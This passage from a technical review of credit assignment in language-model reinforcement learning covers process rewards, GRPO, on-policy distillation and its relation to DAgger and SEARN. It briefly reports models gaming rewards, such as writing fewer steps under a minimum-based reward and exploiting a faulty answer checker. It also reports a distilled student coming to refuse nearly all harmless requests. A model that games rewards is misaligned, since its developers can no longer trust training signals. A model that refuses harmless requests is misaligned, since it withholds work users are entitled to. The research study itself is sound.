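With this change, training on the PRM alone matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps. The best Qwen2.5-Math-7B model was trained with the PRM and with checked answers for a tenth of the training problems. It averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

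Using the minimum encourages models to write fewer steps, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues found that some models wrote only one step or none at all, and they changed the baseline to prevent the single-step case. Long, repetitive responses that the answer checker wrongly accepted could also ruin training within five updates.

An alternative is to use the PRM only to find the first error in a response already known to be wrong, and to penalise only the tokens from that point on. The learner then can't earn extra reward by adding steps that the PRM scores highly. In the failed attempt through B, B is not penalised, which is closer to its true advantage of $+0.1$ than GRPO's shared negative weight. But the method would never penalise A either, because A is correct, so the learner might never learn that it does better with B. The method also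 depends on finding the error, which Math-Shepherd's PRM usually failed to do on ProcessBench.

### The process reward inside GRPO

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) questions whether GRPO needs a separate PRM. GRPO gives each response a single advantage, but when several responses begin with the same tokens, the update for those tokens combines the advantages of all those responses.

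Suppose the learner writes four solutions to the maths problem. Two begin with A and both fail, while the other two begin with B and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.25. Before GRPO's normalisation, the successful solution has an advantage of $+0.75$ and the others $-0.25$. The average advantage is therefore $(0.75-0.25)/2 = +0.25$ for B and $-0.25$ for A. VinePPO's formula would give the same values from these four completions, because it would subtract the overall success rate of 0.25 from the observed success rate after each step, which is 0.5 for B and 0 for A.

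This only works where responses share a prefix. Once a response differs from all the others, its remaining tokens all get the same advantage, as they would if GRPO had no process reward. The paper found enough overlap in real training groups for the effect to matter. But long responses to the same problem usually diverge early, so the hidden reward does little to distinguish their later steps. TreeRL creates overlap deliberately by branching from existing responses.

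The paper also argues that GRPO gives shared prefixes too much weight, because a prefix that appears in four responses contributes to the update four times. Dividing a prefix's contribution by the number of responses that share it improved accuracy in the paper's experiments, with almost no extra computation. Hou and colleagues make a milder correction in TreeRL, dividing by the square root of that number. Neither correction follows from the policy gradient, which should give more weight to prefixes the learner generates more often.

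### Are outcomes statistically enough?

Jia and colleagues ask whether rewards for individual steps reduce the data needed to learn a good policy. They consider a fixed dataset that records only the total reward for each response. One can fit a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to these totals, then use it with any algorithm that requires a reward at every step.

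If $\hat J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under $\hat r$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of responses and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions under consideration. $C$ is the largest ratio between the probability that $\pi$ reaches a state and takes an action there and the probability that the data-collecting policy does. Learning from step rewards also requires an amount of data proportional to $C$, so outcomes are no harder to learn from apart from factors that are polynomial in $H$.

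The theorem is surprising because the same total reward can be divided among the steps in many ways. The proof uses the fact that different routes can lead to the same state. If $\hat r$ misjudged the first half of a response and made up for it in the second, those errors would no longer cancel when a different first half led to the same state. Consider a task with 20 binary choices in which the state records only how many choices have passed. Random choices produce any particular sequence about once in a million attempts, but they make any particular choice at a given position half the time, so $C$ is only 2.

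In text, two different prefixes never lead to the same state. In their analysis of DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes the ratio for complete responses, which can grow exponentially with length. The comparison between outcomes and step rewards still holds, but both may need an enormous amount of data. The polynomial factor can also be large, because the number of responses in the bound grows with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten reasoning steps and 125 million for 500 tokens. These are upper limits, so the real difference may be much smaller.

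The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among those considered and that its step rewards add up to the observed total. Human labels of step correctness don't satisfy the second assumption. A labeler can mark a step wrong even when the solution's final answer is right, and no amount of outcome data would reveal that error.

The theorem assumes that the data already cover good responses and that one can find the best-fitting reward function, so it leaves questions of exploration and computation open. A learner that fails every attempt at a problem has no data covering good responses to it. The theorem also doesn't limit how noisy each update is, which is the problem VinePPO addresses. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. The gains from PAVs and VinePPO are consistent with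 this.

### Agent tasks and equal computation

An agent that browses the web or operates a computer may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails. Restarting an attempt partway through is harder than it is with text alone, but separate attempts often reach the same state. For example, two attempts may reach the same shopping page by different routes, and their transcripts may share few words.

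Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced GiGPO in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Like GRPO, it runs several attempts at the same task. It then looks for states that occur more than once, compares the rewards that follow each action taken from the same state, and adds the result to the advantage for the whole attempt. These comparisons require a shared state but not a shared prefix, so they are still possible after the attempts diverge.

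GiGPO improved on GRPO by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than 9 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both methods used the same number of attempts and amount of memory, and GiGPO's extra comparisons took almost no time. This comparison is therefore a fairer test of denser credit than the results for PAVs, whose labels required millions of completions, or for TreeRL, which trained on more responses.

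VinePPO also outperforms PPO when both train for the same amount of time, but the experiments used short completions and problems with checkable answers. GiGPO can compare actions with little compute because its simulated tasks repeat states exactly. A real website may change between visits, and two agents on the same page may have learned different things on the way there, so the same action could be right for only one of them.

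## Is on-policy distillation DAgger for language models?

A stronger model can supply a signal for every token of a response without step labels, sampled completions or repeated states. On-policy distillation gets this signal as follows:

1. The student, which is the learner, writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response in one pass, which gives its probabilities for the next token at every prefix.
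3. An update moves the student's probabilities at those prefixes towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new responses.

The first two steps of on-policy distillation are the same as in DAgger. The learner produces the prefixes, and a reference policy supplies a target at each one. How closely the third step matches DAgger depends on how it compares the learner with the reference policy.

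### Distillation as imitation

Earlier distillation methods trained the student on fixed text, written by people or by the teacher, so the student was never trained to continue from its own mistakes. Alexander Lin and colleagues connected distillation with imitation learning in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020), whose appendix describes DAgger, including its growing dataset. Their method, ImitKD, trained the student on a mixture of fixed text and its own outputs.

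Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, also tried training on the student's outputs alone. Their framework, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), lets users choose what share of the training text the student writes and how to measure the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's. They describe the teacher as an interactive expert and credit Ross and colleagues' work. As in DAgger, the update ignores the student's influence on which prefixes it will reach.

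The GKD experiments used a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. All the students had already learned the task from examples, because a teacher can't give useful feedback on very poor text. GKD improved the students about twice as much as earlier distillation methods did (2.1 times on summarisation, 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic problems). On summarisation, the smallest student did better when trained with GKD on 5% of the articles and no human summaries than with standard distillation on all the articles and their human summaries.

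MiniLLM, which Gu and colleagues introduced the same year, minimises a difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for whole responses. It uses policy gradients, so each token's update also depends on the tokens after it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, MiniLLM needed several extra techniques to control noise, reward hacking and a bias in response length.

### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

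The method became much more popular after Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025. The post uses only the tokens the student actually wrote and gives each one the weight

$$r_t = \log p(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $p$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. RLHF code already computes such a difference for its KL penalty, so the change can be as small as replacing the frozen starting model with the teacher.

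The post took its inspiration from results for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. The table compares two ways of continuing to train a small Qwen3 model after ordinary distillation:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own test, Thinking Machines first trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer updates and with 50 to 100 times less computation. But the teacher existed only because someone had already paid for the reinforcement learning. The test therefore compares the cost of copying a strategy with the cost of finding it. (The post also reports a saving of 9 to 30 times, which is relative to an extrapolation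 of supervised training.)

Developers have since used several teachers at once. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers, each of which scored the student's own responses.

### Where the match with DAgger holds

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* shows that the match depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL averages the difference in log-probabilities over the teacher's choices, and reverse KL averages it over the student's. At a fixed prefix $s$, the gradient of forward KL is

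$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = -\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

If the teacher always chose the same token at $s$, this would be the ordinary gradient for training a classifier to predict that token, as DAgger does. A real teacher is a "soft" expert that spreads its probability over several tokens. After "prices", it might give "rose" 60%, "climbed" 35% and "fell" almost nothing. These probabilities give a kind of partial credit that DAgger's labels lack, but they reflect how often the teacher would write each word, not how much harm the word does.

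For reverse KL, the direction that reduces the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

This is a policy gradient with Thinking Machines' $r_t$ as the reward. Either direction works with either source of prefixes, which gives four methods:

| Prefixes | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Supervised training on the teacher's text | Offline reinforcement learning |
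| Student's | DAgger with a soft expert | Usual on-policy distillation |

The paper tested all four on mathematics, with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Using the student's prefixes raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and by 3.55 points when training covered up to 4,096 tokens of each response. If compounding errors were the problem, we would expect a larger gain on long responses. However, training on teacher-written text takes less computation, because it can reuse the text and stored probabilities. In a comparison on short responses, it reached about the same accuracy with much less computation.

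Students trained with reverse KL were 2.45 points more accurate on average than those trained with forward KL, the version closest to DAgger, but their responses were much less varied. This loss of variety mattered when GRPO training followed, and forward KL was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. On MATH500, one reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36% during GRPO, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%.

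### Where it fails

DAgger pools its data and retrains on all of it, whereas on-policy distillation normally discards each batch after using it. This difference matters less than it seems to, because Ross and colleagues' analysis covers any no-regret method, which includes taking small gradient steps on fresh data if the loss is convex. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, whether or not the data is pooled.

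Reverse KL is a bigger departure, because it teaches the student little about tokens the student almost never writes. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90% while the student gives it one in a million. The forward-KL gradient for that token's logit has size 0.9, while the reverse-KL gradient has size 0.000016. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that reverse-KL gradients can vanish in this way and that forward-KL gradients can't. In one of their experiments, the student had to learn programming interfaces published after its release. It learned them with forward KL but struggled with reverse KL. When the student was already fairly competent at a task, reverse KL did as well or better.

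The reward $r_t$ also measures agreement with the teacher instead of future success. Suppose the student in the maths problem picks A and B equally often, and the teacher picks A 90% of the time. B's reward is $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. If the teacher picked A only 60% of the time, B's reward would be $-0.22$, even if the teacher's chance of success after each step stayed the same. AggreVaTe would give B a cost of 0.2 in both cases, because the teacher succeeds 100% of the time after A and 80% after B. On-policy distillation thus resembles DAgger and shares its weakness when the student can copy the teacher's first step but not the rest of the teacher's solution.

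The reward does measure success if the teacher is the best policy under a KL penalty and the student is still the frozen starting model. Rafailov and colleagues' result implies that the reward is then proportional to the teacher's advantage. Thinking Machines' test came close to these conditions because the teacher was the student's base model after reinforcement learning, so the rewards at the start of distillation may have shown fairly well which tokens helped. This reasoning doesn't apply to an independently trained teacher.

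### Counting later disagreement

Thinking Machines credits each token only with its own $r_t$. The exact gradient of MiniLLM's objective also includes the rewards of all later tokens, so a token loses credit if it leads to prefixes where the two models' predictions differ. Thinking Machines reports that including later rewards did not improve results in practice.

In the maths problem, suppose the total KL between the student's later choices and the teacher's is 5 after A but only 1 after B. If the teacher picks A 90% of the time, A's own reward is 0.59 and B's is $-1.61$. Subtracting the later KL gives $-4.41$ for A and $-2.61$ for B, so the update now favours B. That happens to be right for this student, because it can't yet finish from A as the teacher does.

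But disagreement with the teacher is a poor measure of failure. Strauss and colleagues trained a small model on its own responses, using updates that included later disagreement with a teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests in a safety dataset, but the student ended up refusing nearly all of them. Updates based on single tokens didn't cause this. Training may favor refusals because, once one has begun, the rest is easy to predict. Ross and Bagnell's driver at the edge of the cliff faces the same danger.

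Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, argue for counting the student's later disagreement with the teacher. They construct a two-step problem in which the student ends up with an expected reward of 2/5 when later disagreement is counted and 1/3 when it is ignored. Strauss and colleagues construct another problem in which counting it makes learning exponentially slower, so neither choice is best for every problem.

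### How feedback makes a model its own teacher

Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, doesn't need a separate teacher. It belongs to a group of self-distillation methods that includes SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues (2026):

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. Training collects feedback on the attempt, such as an error log, a correct solution or another attempt that succeeded.
3. A copy of the model reads the problem, the feedback and the original attempt. Its probabilities at each prefix are the teacher's.
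4. The model, without the feedback, trains towards those probabilities.

For example, if a program crashed on an empty list, a copy of the model that has seen the error message may give a lower probability to the line that caused the crash. The change in probabilities can show where the attempt went wrong, even though the feedback describes the attempt as a whole.

SDPO uses reverse KL and counts only the disagreement at each token. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step of this kind can make a model worse even when the teacher is better. The following numbers illustrate their argument:

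| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after reverse-KL step | Student after forward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 13.6% | 14.0% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 49% | 47.3% | 40.9% |
| Expected reward | | 0.35 | 0.505 | 0.332 | 0.366 |

Both steps move the student a tenth of the way to the teacher. The reverse-KL step averages log-probabilities and then rescales them, so it sharply cuts the probability of the mediocre response and shifts much of it to the bad one. The forward-KL step, to a first approximation, averages the probabilities, which always helps if the teacher is better than the student. The drop in performance from reverse KL is temporary if the teacher stays fixed and the student eventually matches it. But in self-distillation, the teacher is often a slowly updated copy of the student and may get worse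 along with it.

DistIL trains the student with forward cross-entropy on prefixes the student writes, which is DAgger with a soft expert. At a given prefix, this loss has the same gradient as forward KL. DistIL also makes tokens less likely if they lead to disagreement later, which DAgger doesn't do. Cross-entropy is high wherever the teacher is uncertain, so this extra term can penalise a token even if the student matches the teacher perfectly afterwards. The proof that each small step is an improvement treats the prefixes as fixed, so it doesn't cover the extra term.

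For the first experiment, on undergraduate science questions, the feedback was a successful attempt by the model itself. SDPO and DistIL therefore learned from the same right-or-wrong checks as GRPO. The table shows average accuracy over four subjects, taking the best score within five hours of training:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 28.4% |
| GRPO on new responses only | 62.7% | 60.9% |
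| GRPO reusing earlier responses | 71.1% | 62.7% |
| SDPO | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| DistIL | 76.1% | 71.9% |

This is good evidence that a model can extract more from its successful attempts than one shared reward provides. In programming, where the feedback included error logs that GRPO couldn't use, DistIL solved 48.2% of problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. On 738 maths problems chosen because a Qwen model had failed all 512 attempts, GRPO learned nothing, while methods that used reference solutions as feedback could still make progress. DistIL differs from SDPO in the direction of KL and in how it treats later disagreement, so we can't tell from these comparisons which change helped.

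### Does every token need a signal?

Thinking Machines argues that distillation is efficient because it provides information at every token, whereas reinforcement learning provides a roughly fixed amount per response. *DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on more tokens gives better results. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using the rewards of only a random subset of tokens in each response. Training on 80% of the tokens gave 38.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 30.2% for training on all of them. Every share from 40% to 90% did better than using all the tokens.

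Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small student can't absorb so many noisy signals, and the benefit was much smaller with a 4-billion-parameter student (72.6% with 30% of the tokens, compared with 71.2% with all of them). But a random subset gives the same update on average as the full set, with added noise, and over many batches the student still trains on every kind of token. The gain must therefore come from how training responded to the noise, or from chance differences between runs, so it isn't evidence that the omitted tokens were harmful.

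A second experiment bears more directly on which tokens matter. The reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a token that the teacher gives 80% and the student 8% has the same reward as one with 0.1% and 0.01%. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the 10% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, tokens that both models considered very unlikely made up a fifth of the selection but half of the total reward. Replacing them with other high-reward tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%. Their method, DIAL-OPD, ranks tokens by

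$$|r_t|^{1-\beta}\;|p(a_t\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)|^{\beta}.$$

The two tokens in the example rank equally at $\beta=0$, but score 0.72 and 0.0009 at $\beta=1$. With moderate values of $\beta$ and 40% of the tokens, the method beat training on all tokens in every pairing of teacher and student. The gain, averaged over seven tests, was at most 5.25 points.

*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) went as far as using one token per response. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Accuracy is averaged over three mathematics competitions, and the last column gives how far the student remained from the teacher.

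| Tokens used | Accuracy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7% | 0.368 |
| All | 27.5% | 0.190 |
| One at random | 15.6% | 0.299 |
| One with the lowest reward | 26.8% | 0.260 |
| One with the highest reward | 29.0% | 0.750 |

Training on the highest-reward token doubled the student's distance from the teacher but still made the student more accurate than full distillation did, which imitation alone can't explain. In each of nine pairs of models, at least one sparse version matched or beat full distillation, although choosing the best of several versions for each pair favours sparse training. Sparse training saves little computation, because the student still has to generate every response and the teacher has to score every token to find the extreme ones.

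### When the student leads the teacher astray

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation needs a teacher that provides good supervision after any prefix. A language model can always produce next-token probabilities, but they may be a poor guide after an unfamiliar mistake. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, ignoring that they melt. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly by itself, penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. The penalties correctly fell on the tokens that led to the error, but by the end of the response the teacher was predicting the student's error instead of correcting it.

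This problem should grow with the length of the response. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of another paper, describes single-token rewards as brittle on long tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student hasn't encountered in training. A teacher with higher test scores may therefore be a poor choice.

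Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether later tokens carry a weaker signal. They trained a student repeatedly on 64 of its own responses to a single problem and varied how much of each response they used. Using more than the first 1,024 tokens added little accuracy. They then split the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. Training on the last block closed 92% of the gap between student and teacher in that block and 54% of the gap in the first. Late tokens were thus as easy to learn from as early ones, but much of what the student learned from them was the same. Yao and colleagues therefore shortened most responses at random during training, which slightly raised accuracy in mathematics while using about 45% of the usual compute per update.

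The test measures how well the student can match the teacher, not whether the teacher is right. Accuracy was 56.5% after training on the first block and 52.6% after training on the last, so the teacher's advice on the last block may have been somewhat worse, but one problem is not enough to tell. A more direct test would have the teacher complete the student's prefixes and check the answers, as AggreVaTe does.

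## Was the older work inherited or rediscovered?

If a teacher completes a student's response and a program checks the answer, the result is an AggreVaTe cost. Someone could invent this test without knowing AggreVaTe, so a resemblance between two methods is weak evidence that one led to the other. Citations, shared authors and borrowed proofs are better evidence, but researchers may know a paper without citing it, or cite it and use little of it.

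### What later papers cite

The table lists five later works and shows which of the four main algorithms (SEARN, DAgger, AggreVaTe and LOLS) each one discusses by name. None of the five shares an author with any of the papers that introduced those algorithms.

| Later work | Algorithms named | What it credits them with |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues, 2015 | SEARN | Adjusting a policy for its own earlier mistakes |
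| MIXER, Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | SEARN (DAgger is cited but not named) | Training a model on its own predictions |
| RLGF, Chang and colleagues, 2023 | All four | Inspiring its algorithms and several earlier neural methods |
| DistIL, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026 | DAgger | Expert guidance at the prefixes the learner visits |
| Survey of credit assignment, Zhang, 2026 | None | – |

Both 2015 papers discuss SEARN, but neither summary mentions that it measures how much worse every other action would be than the best one. Bengio and colleagues describe SEARN as training a new model in each round to allow for the previous policy's errors. They class it as reinforcement learning and their own method as supervised learning, although SEARN also needs labelled examples. Ranzato and colleagues describe it as searching for the best action at each step and then training a classifier to predict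 that action, which is closer to DAgger. The two papers passed on the idea of training on a model's own prefixes, but not the idea of judging an action by completing the output. When Ranzato and colleagues trained on final scores, they built on REINFORCE.

For Chang and colleagues, the older algorithms were the starting point. Their version of AggreVaTeD is the 2017 algorithm with a PPO update, and they present D²LOLS as a correction of LOLS. There is a personal link too, because Wen Sun, one of the five authors, had led the work on AggreVaTeD. (The lead authors of the LOLS and RLGF papers are both called Chang, but they are different people.)

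SEARNN is another direct descendant, and the SEARNN paper describes it as an adaptation of LOLS to recurrent networks. Distillation is connected to the older work through DAgger, which Lin and colleagues described in 2020 and Agarwal and colleagues credited in 2023.

Agrawal and colleagues name only DAgger, but part of their theory has a longer history. Their proof that the student approaches the teacher's performance extends an analysis from the DR-PO paper, which four of the five RLGF authors co-wrote. The bound depends on how much reward a student can lose by taking one arbitrary action and then letting the teacher finish. DAgger's guarantee contains the same kind of quantity, $u$, and measuring it separately for each action would give AggreVaTe's costs.

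Agrawal and colleagues also repeat Ross and Bagnell's 2014 criticism of DAgger, that training on each choice separately ignores the trouble a choice causes later. Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, measures the later loss, whereas DistIL adds up later disagreement with the teacher. In a test on materials-science questions, Agrawal and colleagues removed this part of the update, which left something very close to DAgger. The model became less accurate and its training less stable. They don't cite AggreVaTe, so they may have found the problem themselves or learned of it from later work.

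### Conservative policy iteration

SEARN and the algorithms used in RLHF have a common ancestor in conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. It improves a policy in small, safe steps by mixing the current policy $\pi$ with a candidate $\pi'$ that seems better at the states $\pi$ visits. As in SEARN, $\pi'$ makes each decision with probability $\beta$.

The mixture is cautious because $\pi$'s advantages predict the effect of one changed decision, with $\pi$ making all the others. They don't predict the effect of several changes at once. Suppose an output has 20 decisions and $\beta = 0.01$. The candidate then makes exactly one decision in 16.5% of outputs and more than one in only 1.7%. For small $\beta$, the change in expected reward is therefore close to

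$$T\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions. The error in this approximation shrinks with $\beta^2$, so a small enough step towards a better candidate must help.

*Search-based Structured Prediction*, the SEARN paper, adapts this proof to outputs of limited length and includes higher-order terms. Kakade and Langford move towards a better policy, so their first-order term is a gain, whereas SEARN moves away from an initial policy that uses the correct answers, so its first-order term, $T\beta\,\ell_h(h')$, is a loss. Both terms measure the effect of changing one decision and letting the current policy complete the output. The proof was certainly inherited, since Langford co-wrote both papers and the SEARN paper credits the earlier one.

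Daumé has said that conservative policy iteration appealed to them partly because it assumes training can restart from earlier states, which structured prediction allows.

TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaced the mixture with a limit on how far the new policy's probabilities can move from the old ones. PPO's clipping is a simpler way to keep updates small. Agrawal and colleagues describe conservative policy iteration and TRPO as methods designed to improve the policy with each small update, and PPO and GRPO as approximations to the same principle. RLHF has used PPO since 2019, so it inherited part of the theory behind SEARN whether or not its developers had read about it.

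Kakade and Langford also recommended starting from a varied set of states, so that a policy is trained on states it would rarely reach by itself. Drew Bagnell, later a co-author of DAgger and AggreVaTe, worked on a related idea in 2003. PPO for language models normally starts every response from the prompt alone. Chang and colleagues brought back varied starting points in PPO++, citing Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration as their motivation.

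VinePPO may also belong to this family. TRPO has a variant called "vine" that runs several roll-outs from the same state in a simulator, and VinePPO does much the same from the start of each reasoning step. The shared name suggests that the idea of sampling completions came to VinePPO from reinforcement learning rather than from SEARN.

Shared authors can also wrongly suggest that a method was inherited. Schulman co-wrote the TRPO and PPO papers and also *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which got its step labels from human annotators rather than from roll-outs.

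### Other routes to the same calculation

Math-Shepherd's step labels resemble SEARN's costs, but their source is outside structured prediction. The paper presents them as inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position by sampling how play might continue. This is better evidence of rediscovery than a missing citation would be, because it explains where the idea came from.

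Outcome reward models, which can also estimate a prefix's value, have their own origin in verifiers that choose between finished solutions.

Zhang's survey omits structured prediction from its history entirely. It begins the history of reinforcement learning for language models with RLHF in 2022 and lists Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM, GRPO and DeepSeek-R1 as the foundational works. This is partly because Zhang searched for work published since January 2024, using phrases such as "credit assignment", "process reward" and "reward decomposition". The SEARN paper is older and describes its method in other terms, such as "cost-sensitive classification".

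Yet Zhang arrives at a close relative of SEARN's cost. To measure the credit of an action, one restores the state before it, tries both the action and an alternative, and completes both outputs under the same policy $\rho$. If $q$ is the rule that chooses the alternative, the credit is

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^\rho(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q}\big[Q^\rho(s,a')\big].$$

If $q$ always chooses the best action, this is SEARN's cost with the sign reversed. If $q$ and $\rho$ are both the learner, it is the learner's advantage. In the maths problem with two first steps, A's credit is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ compared with the learner's best step, B, and $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ compared with its average choice.

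Zhang also notes that using the same random numbers for both completions can change the noise without changing the quantity being measured. SEARN used this technique when it sampled a single completion per action. But the survey cites textbooks on causal inference, the study of what would have happened under a different action, in the surrounding argument, so causal inference is a more likely source for Zhang's definition than SEARN.

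An old question has returned in a similar way. Zhang asks whether a fixed computation budget should go to many responses with crude credit or to fewer responses with precise credit, and finds no paper that answers this systematically. Daumé has said that the same trade-off had interested him since his dissertation. He found it hard to convince himself that spending ten times as long on one training example was better than using ten different examples.

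### Why SEARN spread slowly, according to Daumé

Daumé has given his own account of why few researchers adopted the older methods. It begins with a 2005 workshop paper in which he, Langford and Marcu argued that one could treat structured prediction as reinforcement learning and solve it with existing algorithms such as conservative policy iteration. He says the idea grew mainly out of Collins and Roark's work on parsing. In the early 2010s he promoted it at language processing and machine learning conferences, but only a very small group took it up.

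By 2017, Daumé thought he had spent too much effort on the wrong audience. He had tried to persuade researchers who worked on conditional random fields and max-margin methods, and so already had solutions to structured prediction. He concluded that he should have approached people with unusual problems that those solutions didn't fit.

This is one participant's view of how others received his work, but the published results are consistent with it. SEARN's lead on tagging tasks was small, so a specialist in the other methods had little reason to switch. The case for SEARN was stronger in summarisation, where the loss can't be split into a score for each word.

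Neural networks then removed one of the main advantages of conditional random fields, exact search by dynamic programming. Bengio and colleagues note that dynamic programming doesn't work for recurrent networks, because their state depends on the whole prefix. Beam search can keep only a few candidates. Generating an output one decision at a time, as SEARN does, became the normal approach.

Daumé regards scheduled sampling as DAgger under a new name, or more precisely as Data as Demonstrator, a 2015 algorithm that takes its targets from the correct sequence whatever the model has produced. Ranzato and colleagues also equated the two in 2015, and they call scheduled sampling "Data as Demonstrator". The two opinions aren't fully independent, because Daumé endorsed Ranzato's comments on the subject.

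Bengio and colleagues saw a larger difference between their method and SEARN. They considered theirs much faster because it trains one network continuously, whereas SEARN trains a new classifier in each round. Their method still produces prefixes in nearly the same way as SEARN, choosing at random at each position between the model's token and the correct one. When they made this choice once per sentence instead, the results were much worse.

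Scheduled sampling differs from both older algorithms in its targets, which don't depend on the model's earlier mistakes. "Renamed" therefore fairly describes its relation to Data as Demonstrator but is too strong for its relation to DAgger.

Daumé also argued that structured prediction is much simpler than reinforcement learning in general, because the transitions are known and the learner can restart at will, so it can explore as many continuations as computation allows. He thought SEARN and DAgger made too little use of this freedom. LaSO, by contrast, kept several partial outputs in a beam. In semantic parsing, which can turn questions into database queries, researchers generated several queries, ran them all and rewarded those that returned the right answer.

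GRPO similarly samples a group of solutions and checks their answers, but this resemblance doesn't show that it came from semantic parsing. A reader objected that reinforcement learning can often restart too, citing TRPO's repeated roll-outs in a simulator. Daumé agreed but said that even ten passes over a dataset would try only a very small share of the possible outputs.

### Where the reference policy comes from

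SEARN and DAgger also depended on a reference policy that was easy to compute, which text generation lacked. In structured prediction, the correct outputs in the training data supplied one. *Search-based Structured Prediction* proves that computing an optimal initial policy is no harder than a search that max-margin training already requires. For some problems, computing the policy takes constant time while that search is NP-hard. A reference policy was therefore a modest requirement compared with those of competing methods in 2009.

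AggreVaTe needs a policy that can complete the learner's responses well, and Ranzato and colleagues had already pointed out that text generation generally had no practical way to get one. Early RLHF had a reward model, which could score responses but not write them, and PPO needed only the score. Someone who knew AggreVaTe could reasonably have chosen PPO, so AggreVaTe's absence from early RLHF doesn't show that the developers were unaware of it.

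Pretrained language models later provided the missing policy, which is the central observation of Chang and colleagues' 2023 paper. Such a model can continue almost any text reasonably well, and their algorithms don't require optimal continuations. They treat this guide policy as a black box that only has to produce text, so it could be a different language model or even a person. In their main experiments, the guide was PPO's starting model, so it required no extra training data.

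The teacher in DistIL is closer to SEARN's original initial policy. The SEARN paper writes that policy as $\pi(s,\mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{c}$ contains the losses of the possible outputs. DistIL's teacher is $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,f)$, the student model with access to feedback $f$, such as an error log or a correct solution. Both policies use information that is available only in training, so the learner must act without it.

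SEARN's policy is optimal by definition, provided one can compute it, whereas a language model acting as teacher may misinterpret the feedback. Agrawal and colleagues must therefore assume that the teacher earns at least as much reward as the student on average. They also cite evidence that self-distillation can harm reasoning by suppressing a model's uncertainty. Their training objective needs only tokens sampled from the teacher, not its probabilities, so a human expert could be the teacher, as in the racing game on which Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger.
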